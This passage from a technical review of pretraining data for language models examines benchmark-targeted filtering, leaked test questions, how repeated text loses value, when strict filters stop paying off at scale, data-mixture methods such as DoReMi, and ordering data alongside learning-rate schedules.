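|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 3.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 3.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 |
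| SciQ | Science exam questions | 2.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | Broad multiple-choice exam | 3.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Core average | All ten | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

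Target-Core saves nine tenths of the compute on ARC-Easy but less than half on Winogrande. The Apple researchers suggest that selection helps most when the useful information is in particular documents, as facts are, and least when any ordinary text teaches the skill. This explanation fits ARC and Winogrande, but it fits the trivia tests less well, since they depend on facts and their multiplier is only about 3 to 4.

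PIQA is the most striking case. Filtering aimed at PIQA and the other Core benchmarks gives a multiplier of 9.5, whereas filtering aimed at the 39 benchmarks outside Core gives 0.4, which is worse than no filtering. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens scored 77.8% with Target-Noncore, 78.2% with no filter and 81.6% with Target-Core. PIQA accuracy rises so slowly with compute that this 3.8-point range corresponds to a more than 20-fold difference in compute. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the same pattern appears in the other pool and repeated runs on one dataset varied by only about 0.4 points.

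A multiplier for data means little unless its benchmark is named, because a single dataset's multiplier can vary widely between benchmarks. In the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, DCLM-Baseline has a multiplier of 10.2 on ARC-Easy, 8.7 on ARC-Challenge and 5.7 on MMLU, but 1.2 on HellaSwag, 1.1 on WebQuestions and 1.0 on PIQA. All six figures are correct and come from the same models, so a developer could describe the dataset in very different ways by choosing which to report.

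Word frequencies alone predict much of this pattern. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* compares how often a benchmark's words occur in the benchmark and in each training dataset. Among models with 3.36 billion parameters trained on C4, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, a closer match in vocabulary went with a higher score on all eight benchmarks. C4, the oldest and least filtered of the three, came first on HellaSwag and PIQA. Differences between datasets in style and subject could produce the same correlation, so the researchers also filtered DCLM-Baseline more and more strictly for vocabulary that matched seven tests. Accuracy on those seven rose at every step, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend.

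### What a targeted dataset loses elsewhere

The Apple researchers tested the most extreme form of specialization by choosing text to resemble one benchmark at a time. Text chosen to resemble HellaSwag raised the HellaSwag score from 56.1% to 61.5% but lowered the TriviaQA score from 33.7% to 15.6%. Text chosen to resemble TriviaQA raised the TriviaQA score to 48.8%. Five of the ten single-benchmark datasets produced a lower Core average than unfiltered text. Choosing text to resemble all ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses on those ten.

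It still had losses outside the set. The researchers also tested the models from the longer runs (7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens) on the 39 benchmarks that Target-Core had not aimed at. The scores below are for the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool.

| Training data | Ten Core benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Target-Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
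| Target-Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Target-Core scores highest on the Core benchmarks it was designed for, but on the other 39 it scores below both other selections and only matches unfiltered text. Its multiplier over unfiltered text on those 39 is therefore about 1 at this scale, compared with 4.7 on the Core benchmarks in the compute-optimal runs. On symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and formal logic, it scores below unfiltered text (20.8 against 22.5). It does better in the Nemotron-CC pool, where it scores 48.5 on the 39 benchmarks against 45.0 for unfiltered text, but DCLM-Baseline scores 50.4.

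The comparison isn't entirely even. The 39 benchmarks come from DataComp-LM's own test suite, and Li and colleagues used some of them to choose DCLM-Baseline's classifier. Target-Noncore was built to target them directly. Only Target-Core and the unfiltered text were made without using these benchmarks, so DCLM-Baseline's lead may be partly due to specialization. The Apple researchers make a similar point about the field, that repeated benchmark testing pushes every selection method toward specialization and BETR only speeds up the process.

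An independent test found BETR less reliable when it had several targets. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) used BETR as a baseline for a rival method, with models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. Selecting data for each of six benchmarks separately raised the average score on the targeted benchmark to 48.8%, from 44.9% with random text. Using one dataset to target all six lowered the average to 44.4%. The researchers built that dataset by selecting text for each benchmark separately and merging the results, whereas the Apple team ranks documents against all the examples at once. The drop is therefore evidence against merging separate selections more than against BETR, but it shows that the benefit of targeting can disappear when several targets share one dataset.

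### Checks for leaked test questions

Specialization is different from contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions. The Apple team targeted only the benchmarks' training questions and removed passages from DCLM-RefinedWeb that matched Core test questions. When they targeted the test questions instead, average accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% with the training questions, so BETR does not seem to depend on access to the test questions.

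Nemotron-CC, which the team left unchanged, could still contain reworded test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that reworded questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had entered the training data of a model called Soofi S. The model's GPQA score rose slowly, as it would have with real learning, and the developers discovered the problem only after outsiders inspected the data.

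Quality filters can increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, planted 35 benchmark questions among other documents and scored everything with four quality classifiers. Of the four, DCLM's classifier ranked the planted questions highest. If a pool contains test questions, a strict filter of this kind would keep them while discarding most of the other text, making the multiplier look larger than it is.

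Leaks probably explain little of Target-Core's gain, though, because its multiplier over no filtering is 4.7 both in Nemotron-CC and in the pool from which the researchers had removed matching passages.

### Better scores without better prediction

A filter can also raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting good text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that classifiers had filtered to different degrees. Each classifier was trained to recognize a different reference set of supposedly high-quality text. For most reference sets, stricter filtering kept raising accuracy on ARC-Easy. Loss on the reference set itself usually fell at first and then rose. With the strictest filters, some models predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages.

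The cause lies in what the classifier's score measures. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. A document can score well by being common in the reference set or by being rare on the web. Strict filtering therefore favors text that is unlike ordinary web pages, and neglects the part of the reference set that reads like them. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference set into ten groups by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top group and sharply raised it on the bottom group. The top group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy.

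This could help if the neglected text is the worst part of the reference set, as the researchers believe. They also found that one round of filtering can improve on the reference text. A model trained directly on a large reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on web text filtered to match that set reached 53.8%. But the same strict filter can save compute on ARC-Easy and waste it on predicting the reference text, so whether the multiplier is above or below one depends on the measure. Nait Saada and colleagues tested small models, mostly on ARC-Easy, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. No reference set they tested was best on every task.

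Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that filtering too strictly can make a model worse. He used the same type of filter as GPT-3, a classifier that favors pages resembling those linked from Reddit, and varied the share of documents discarded from 41% to 93%. Each setting produced 40 gigabytes of text, so any difference came from which documents were kept, not from the amount of text. As the filter became stricter, the average accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and the best setting differed between tasks.

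Gao attributes the decline to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. A classifier's score reflects both real quality and superficial features correlated with it. A loose filter removes obvious junk. Among the top few percent, most documents are decent, so the superficial features determine which ones stay. Gao checked this by counting book-like documents. Their share held steady until the filter had discarded about 60% of the text, then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, whose passages resemble books, fell at a somewhat stricter setting. The turning point depends on the classifier and the tests. In DataComp-LM, a filter that kept 10% of documents beat looser ones.

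Style is one such superficial feature. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and between 5% and 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on which of three classifiers scored them. This shows that the classifiers were not scoring educational content alone. However, they trained no models on the rewritten pages, which may really be better training text.

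### How much of the gain carries over

Target-Noncore provides the best evidence that filtering does more than raise scores on the benchmarks it targets. It targeted none of the Core benchmarks, and the researchers did not adjust it after seeing Core results. Its multiplier over no filtering on those benchmarks was still 3.1 in one pool and 3.0 in the other, compared with 4.7 for Target-Core. Targeting the benchmarks used for scoring therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of about 3 carries over to benchmarks the method did not target.

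The advantage over an existing good filter shrinks more. Target-Noncore's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline, found by dividing their multipliers over no filtering, is about 1.2 in DCLM-RefinedWeb and 1.6 in Nemotron-CC, compared with 1.8 and 2.5 for Target-Core. In the longer runs on DCLM-RefinedWeb, Target-Noncore and DCLM-Baseline scored within 0.2 points of each other on Core. Much of BETR's headline gain over DCLM-Baseline therefore comes from choosing data to match the tests.

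The gain seems to generalize because the targets are varied. When the researchers added the 39 benchmarks in random order, Core accuracy barely changed over the first five and then rose reliably as more were added. Text selected to resemble all 39 benchmarks gave a Core average of 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for unfiltered text. Text selected to resemble only English Wikipedia gave 55.9%, and text selected to resemble only GitHub gave 52.3%.

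The experiments also did not identify a single best set of documents. DCLM-Baseline and Target-Noncore shared only 32% of their selected documents, yet produced models with almost the same scores. Target-Core and Target-Noncore shared 47% and produced models with different strengths. The Apple researchers expect the conflict between specialized and general data to ease in larger models, which did best with looser filters. Both this expectation and the factor of 3 are based only on English benchmarks. The study did not cover code or other languages, or test whether the gains persist after the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

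## Whether filtering gains last as compute grows

Most filtering experiments had more good text than their training runs needed. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study, the selected tenth of Nemotron-CC held 630 billion tokens, while the compute-optimal runs with 7 billion parameters needed only 140 billion. Production models often train on 15 trillion tokens or more, and a run of that length would go through the same selection about 24 times. A looser filter would leave more text and need fewer repeats, but the average document would be worse. The better choice depends on how quickly text loses value when repeated and how much a model can learn from the discarded text.

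### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters on samples of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs (full passes through the data). From the loss on held-out text, they fitted a law for the effective data D′, the number of fresh tokens that would have been as useful as the repeated ones:

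D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The fit gave a value of about 15, so each further epoch is worth about 6% less than the one before. For one trillion unique tokens, the law gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed (trillions) | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillions) |
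|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 16 |

Training for four epochs on the same data works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. Beyond about 16 epochs, the returns fall quickly and eventually stop. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) gives the limit on effective data as (1 + R*) × U, where U is the number of unique tokens and R* is a fitted constant that is larger when repeated data loses its value more slowly.

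The value for 40 epochs is probably too optimistic. The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, but the loss of some models began to rise partway through training. At 44 epochs, the formula predicted a much lower final loss than Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

An invented example shows what the law implies for filtering. A developer has 20 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, and a filter picks out the best 2 trillion, each worth two ordinary tokens. The table shows what training runs of different lengths are worth, in trillions of fresh ordinary tokens.

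| Length of run | Filtered text | Unfiltered text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 31 | 20 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 47 | 39 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 55 | 57 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 62 | 90 | 0.7 |

The filter's advantage shrinks with every repeat and disappears at about 56 trillion tokens, after 28 epochs of the filtered text. The example assumes that good text and ordinary text lose value at the same rate when repeated. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found this to be roughly true of C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. The better datasets produced better models, but they did not lose value any more slowly when repeated.

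### The best strictness at each budget

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that the gain from filtering reversed with more training in models that match images with captions. The filter kept the 10% of a DataComp pool of 128 million captioned images whose captions fitted the images best. After 128 million training examples, filtering had raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each selected image about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy.

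Using a newer scoring method, Goyal and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that it was best to train on the top 10% of the pool for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth of the pool was less useful than a first pass through the third-best tenth. These numbers may not apply to text, or even to larger collections of images. This kind of training compares examples with one another, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that with a pool ten times as large, the point at which looser filtering becomes better could come much later.

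The Apple researchers found the same trend in language models that saw each token only once. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, ranked by similarity to benchmark questions. The strictest filter was best below 1e21 FLOP, the top 10% was best around 1e22, and the top 30% was best beyond 1e23. A simple formula summarizes the trend, where F is the best percentage to keep and C is training compute in FLOP:

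F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

The runs behind these curves stopped at 6e21 FLOP, so the result for 1e23 is an extrapolation. The formula shouldn't be taken literally near 100%, because the researchers tested only four thresholds and warn that another curve might fit better there. It reaches 100% at about 4e25 FLOP, which is less than the largest developers already use. Keeping all of Nemotron-CC is very different from keeping all of the web, since its makers had already filtered it and rephrased part of it.

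Scarcity cannot explain this trend, because no text was repeated. The researchers suggest that larger models can extract more from noisier but more varied text. In line with this, the best threshold moved much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size for longer. In a very large run, therefore, the text that passes a strict filter runs out, and, separately, the model benefits less from the filtering.

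### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues compared datasets by the best loss a model could reach on them with unlimited compute. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's pool and made five filtered versions of it. One filter kept only pages that a classifier recognized as English, which left 28.2% of the tokens. Another removed pages with many repeated lines or phrases and left 45.3%. A third required at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of", and left 50.4%. The fourth applied all of RefinedWeb's heuristic rules, and the fifth applied the full DCLM-Baseline pipeline, which left only about 14 million tokens.

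The study's models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers trained for more and more steps and tuned weight decay, which discourages memorization by keeping a model's parameters small. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. None of these is raw web text, so the evaluation did not obviously favor the unfiltered pool.

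With little compute, the unfiltered pool produced the worst models. Even after 100 billion training tokens, the 15-million-parameter model did worse on it than on the four loosest of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on English text with the unfiltered pool than with any filtered version, even though nearly three quarters of the pool had failed the test for English. Larger models reached this point earlier.

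The repetition law makes part of this result unsurprising. RefinedWeb's rules left 87 million tokens, which are worth at most 1.4 billion fresh tokens however often they are repeated. The limit for the whole pool is almost 11 billion. With unlimited compute, the filtered text could therefore give better results than the whole pool only if the discarded text was almost useless or harmful. The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is especially uneven, so the researchers also ran that pipeline on a larger sample, which left 100 million tokens after filtering. The whole pool still gave better results. The more informative finding is that poor text did no lasting harm to the larger models.

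Loss may make strict filters look worse than they are, though. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise benchmark accuracy while the loss on good text gets worse. Mohri and colleagues did see roughly the same pattern on three easy benchmarks, with much more noise, but their models were too small to be tested usefully on an exam such as MMLU, where filters have some of their largest multipliers.

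### How bad the text can be

The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the pool. The first was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words. The second was additional web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

Adding either shuffled pages or random words raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model, and longer training did not close the gap. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages did better than those trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except at the largest dose, where training stopped before they overtook them. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and the model could learn from these pages because they were not in the original sample. The random words contained no such information, and they did less harm as the models grew.

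Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which good and bad data are easy to tell apart. A large enough network can use separate parts to handle each, but a small one has to share its capacity between them. The explanation would not cover false statements that look just like true ones. If a model often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen, the researchers expect it to learn that. To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Four subjects are a small sample, and the researchers chose them because their rare keywords are easy to search for.

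### The extrapolation to 1e30 FLOP

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between raw text and text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook filtered text after about one epoch of the smallest pool, three epochs of a 2-billion-token pool and ten epochs of the largest. With a pool 15 times as large, raw text therefore needed roughly 150 times as much compute to do so. Larger models needed fewer epochs, while for the 80-million-parameter model, raw text did not overtake filtered text on the largest pool.

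The researchers fitted two scaling laws to extend this to the full 240 trillion tokens, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both predict that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 1e30 FLOP. The study, published in May 2026, puts the largest pretraining runs at about 5e26 FLOP, so reaching that point would take about 2,000 times as much compute. It also cites a forecast of runs of 1e29 FLOP by 2030, which would be about a tenth of the compute needed.

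This prediction is much less certain than the small-scale results. The pools in the experiment differ in size by a factor of 15, and the prediction extrapolates by a further factor of 24,000. The points lie very close to each fitted line, but each line has at most one point per model size and five in total, and some of those points rely on crossings projected from unfinished curves. The two laws also agree less than they appear to. At 1e30 FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained for 42 epochs on the pool. Training for four epochs instead implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters and fewer than six tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal ratio of about 20.

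Some differences between the small pools and the real web would delay the crossing. The full crawl contains many duplicates but small samples of it contain few, so the real pool has less new text than its size suggests. The researchers also left out synthetic data, which might add to the supply of good text and so delay the need for the text that filtering removes. They doubt that duplicates would change their general conclusion, and they acknowledge that filtering will remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

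The 1e30 figure also applies only to the loosest useful filtering, where the choice is between basic heuristic rules and no rules. Looser quality classifiers would presumably start to outperform strict ones well below that figure, as they did in the Apple experiments.

### Evidence that the gains persist

By contrast, the Apple study reports multipliers of 1.8 to 2.8 over rival filters at every scale it tested, from 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP, so the gain is unlikely to be limited to small models. However, the study assumes an unlimited supply of text, and most of these comparisons are between two filters that each keep 10% of the tokens. If keeping 10% became too strict, both filters would be hurt in the same way, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The steady multiplier therefore shows that better ranking stays useful as compute grows, but it doesn't show that discarding 90% of the text stays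 useful too.

To test repetition, Fang and colleagues trained models either for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline or for one epoch on a RefinedWeb sample ten times as large. The models trained on repeated DCLM-Baseline text scored higher on CORE at every budget tried, up to a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens (1.9e22 FLOP). This result depended on adjusting the training recipe. At the largest size, the model trained for ten epochs scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much, compared with 55.0 for one epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text. A developer who repeated data without adjusting the recipe would therefore underestimate the value of repetition.

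This agrees with Muennighoff's law and does not contradict Mohri and colleagues. Ten epochs are worth 7.8 epochs of fresh text, so filtering is better if each filtered token is worth at least 1.3 ordinary ones, and DCLM's classifier probably exceeds that. At 40 or 100 epochs, each filtered token would need to be worth far more. Fang and colleagues expect that once text is much scarcer than compute, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would be better than many epochs of DCLM-Baseline.

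A developer can also repeat the best documents more often than the rest. When Fang and colleagues had far more text than they needed, the best method was to take each top-ranked document once, which scored 46.1 on CORE, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of DCLM-Baseline. When the supply was only about twice what the run needed, it was best to include several copies of the best documents and fewer copies of lower-ranked ones. Mohri and colleagues did not test such mixtures, so their evidence against discarding text does not extend to ranking it.

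Muennighoff and colleagues also compared filters in runs with too little text. Keeping the quarter of C4 that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best improved benchmark scores, even though this meant repeating the text almost twice. Stricter deduplication, which left enough text for a quarter of the run, did not help. They recommend filtering only noisy datasets, and otherwise extending the data by repeating text and adding code.

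### A theory in which the gain grows

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) describes conditions under which the multiplier from selection would increase with scale. The paper analyzes a perceptron, a very simple machine-learning model that sorts examples into two classes. With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples, because most new examples repeat information from earlier ones. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the classes, each one adds new information, and the error can fall exponentially.

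One condition is that the share kept must shrink as the pool grows. With any fixed share, the error soon returns to the 1/P law, so selection gives a constant saving but does not steepen the slope. The ranking must also be almost perfect. The theory measures ranking quality by the angle between the true boundary and the ranking model's boundary. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Finally, there must be plenty of data, because a learner with few examples does better with the easy ones.

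Sorscher and colleagues confirmed the main predictions on image classifiers, where error fell faster than a power law as they selected more strictly from larger pools. But on ImageNet, which people had already curated, even with the best rankings they could discard only about a fifth of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law. DCLM-Baseline keeps far less than that, but it selects for quality, whereas the theory concerns examples that are redundant because they are too easy.

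Frontier pretraining is also moving away from the theory's conditions, since the theory applies only when the pool of text grows faster than the training set. Training runs have been getting longer while the web has stayed roughly the same size, so each run uses a larger share of the available text, and the best filter gets looser instead of stricter.

### The shape of f(C)

With a fixed filter threshold and ample text, the multiplier f(C) is above 1 and nearly flat over the tested range, though it will probably decline somewhat once the model is large enough to do better with a looser threshold. When the filtered text runs short and has to be repeated, f falls with each further epoch and eventually drops below 1. A developer can keep f from dropping below 1 by loosening the filter as budgets grow, because keeping all the text is always an option, but f still shrinks toward 1.

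The position of a run on this curve depends on its length relative to the filtered supply. The repetition law gives a rough idea for DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens:

| Length of run (trillions of tokens) | Epochs | Equivalent fresh tokens (trillions) | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 14 | 93% |
| 23.8 (Reflection's Beam) | 6 | 21 | 87% |
| 100 | 26 | 50 | 50% |

At the length of recent runs, repetition only slightly reduces the gain from a strict filter, so a multiplier of 2 measured on fresh text could mostly hold. At 100 trillion tokens, repetition would remove half the value of the training text, and a looser filter would probably be better. These estimates use a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to models with at most 9 billion parameters. Fang and colleagues found that larger models tolerate repetition less well for the same number of training tokens,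 so the gain could start to shrink earlier in a very large model. New sources of good text would delay this decline.

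## Experiments on data mixtures and the order of training data

Without changing the documents, a developer can choose how much of each source to train on and when in the run to use it. Better mixtures have saved about as much compute as a good filter, but mostly when compared with weak baselines. The gains from ordering the data are smaller and depend on a training setting that many early experiments did not account for.

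### Choosing a mixture by excess loss

The Pile, a public dataset, combines 22 sources, such as Wikipedia, research papers, code and a web crawl called Pile-CC. Its makers set each source's share by judgment. Testing many alternatives at full size would take too much compute, so *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used two small models to choose the shares for a large one.

They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture. Its loss on a document shows how well a model of that size can learn to predict such text. They then trained a proxy model of the same size and measured its excess loss on each source throughout training. Excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative values counted as zero. A high excess loss means the text is learnable but the proxy has not yet learned it. Random strings of characters have a high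 loss in both models, and boilerplate has a low loss in both, so neither has much excess loss.

After each training step, the software adjusts the weight of every source:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(excess loss)

It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If two sources start at 50% each and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, their weights become 55% and 45%. The weights also determine how much each source counts in the proxy's training, so training shifts toward the sources with the highest excess loss. The average weights over the whole proxy run become the mixture for the large model.

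DoReMi raised Pile-CC's share from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv's from 11% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture needed 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that the baseline reached after 200,000, which Xie and colleagues report as a 2.6-fold saving. After all 200,000 steps, its average score on five language tasks was 6.5 points higher than the baseline's. The two small models used 8% as much compute as the full-length large run, and including them lowers the saving to about 2.2-fold. Loss fell on all 22 sources, even those whose shares were cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that the easiest and hardest sources need few examples, and that training on the rest also improves performance on them.

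The saving depended on the starting mixture and the size of the proxy. On Google's GLaM dataset, which has only eight sources, one round of DoReMi gave about the same accuracy as equal shares. A second round, starting from the first round's mixture, matched shares that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. On The Pile, proxies with 150 million or 1 billion parameters gave almost twofold savings, and the larger one gave more weight to a different web source. Much of the gain on The Pile probably came from correcting a default mixture with little broad web text, and a developer who already trains mostly on such text could not repeat that gain.

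### Later tests of mixture methods

Later tests only partly support DoReMi. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared four published methods with giving each source an equal share, on six combinations of sources. DoReMi beat equal shares on three of them. On a combination of web text, code and Wikipedia, its perplexity (e to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 48.5, compared with 41.6 for equal shares. None of the four methods beat equal shares on every combination. The models had only 160 million parameters and trained on less than a billion tokens, and most combinations had two or three sources. The results therefore cast doubt on DoReMi's reliability more than on the 2.6-fold saving at 8 billion parameters, which the study did not try to reproduce.

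The choice between automated methods may matter little at larger scales. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. Its own method scored 48.50% on average, compared with 48.22% for RegMix, the best of the older automated methods.

*RegMix* (2024) uses regression to choose a data mixture. It trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters and a different random mixture of 17 sources, and fitted a formula that predicts performance from each source's share of the data. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. *RegMix-D* (2026) extends this method to mixtures that change during training, and reports better results than *RegMix* with only 128 tiny models.

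*Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) tested the design choices behind such methods one by one during data preparation for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It found that models with 1 million parameters are too small to guide the choice of mixture. Their rankings of mixtures had a correlation of 0.73 with the rankings at 1 billion parameters, compared with more than 0.89 for models with at least 15 million. The number of small runs needed also grew in proportion to the number of data sources.

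In one experiment with 64 sources and a model of 1 billion parameters, the best mixture needed about a third as many steps (a reported 3.05-fold reduction) to match the result of training on 100 billion tokens in natural proportions, where each source's share reflects its size. A developer who had already adjusted the shares by hand would gain less. The researchers chose the mixture to improve predictions of the right answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense, and measured success on the same tasks. As with filters that target benchmarks, part of the saving may not carry over to other uses.

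### Saving the best data for last

Curriculum learning originally meant training on easy examples before hard ones, but in work on language models it often means training on low-quality text before high-quality text. The usual argument is that models partly forget what they learned early, so the best text should come late. Mid-training is a coarser version in which the developer trains mostly on web text, then switches to a smaller collection with more mathematics, code and other selected material for the last part of the run.

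However, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters, usually falls during that last part. Large steps speed up learning but also make the model more sensitive to random variation between batches of text, and smaller steps near the end reduce this noise. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it steady and lowers it only near the end. Under either schedule, text in the last batches changes the model much less than it would have earlier.

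In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, either in random order or sorted by the dataset's quality score with the best documents last. At a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out text. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower final value, and it mostly disappeared when the rate fell to nearly zero.

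Average accuracy on eight benchmarks shows a smaller and less regular effect:

| Learning rate | Random order | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Steady, then decay | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 |

Averaging the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model reduces noise without lowering the learning rate. With this averaging and a constant learning rate, sorting added a full point, but the result was only 0.4 points above the best ordinary run. The loss measurements probably overstate the benefit of sorting, because the held-out text was of high quality, like the text that the sorted runs trained on last. The benchmarks are a fairer test, though differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

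Sorting helped more when good text was scarce. In a mid-training experiment, average accuracy rose from 47.5 with random order and standard decay to 48.7 with sorting, averaging and a constant learning rate. Averaging alone reached 47.7. The best results came from adding a mild decay, to about a third of the peak rate instead of the usual three-hundredth. Luo and colleagues report an overall gain of 1.64 points over random order with standard decay.

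### When the learning rate should fall

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines mid-training in more than 250 runs. In the main series, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematics. At each percentage, the researchers varied when the model saw the mathematics. At 10%, for example, the mathematics filled the last tenth of this second phase when unmixed and the last fifth when mixed evenly with web text.

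The best time to introduce the mathematics data depended on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate fell throughout the phase, introducing the data earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate stayed constant, saving it all for the end was best.

Loss was lowest when the learning rate stayed high after mathematics was introduced and fell only near the end. In all 19 series of runs that varied the decay, it worked best to start the decay in the last 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematics. For the 630-million-parameter model with an abrupt switch to pure mathematics and a 10% budget, that means keeping the learning rate high until the last 4% of the phase. The study reports loss rather than a compute multiplier. Loss on web text rose as the mathematics became more concentrated at the end.

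The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found the same interaction in a smaller experiment that raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. With the steady-then-decay schedule, this gave the best score of the four runs, 38.10. With cosine decay, the run with extra curated text scored slightly below a run without it. The report suggests that the learning rate under the cosine schedule was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new material.

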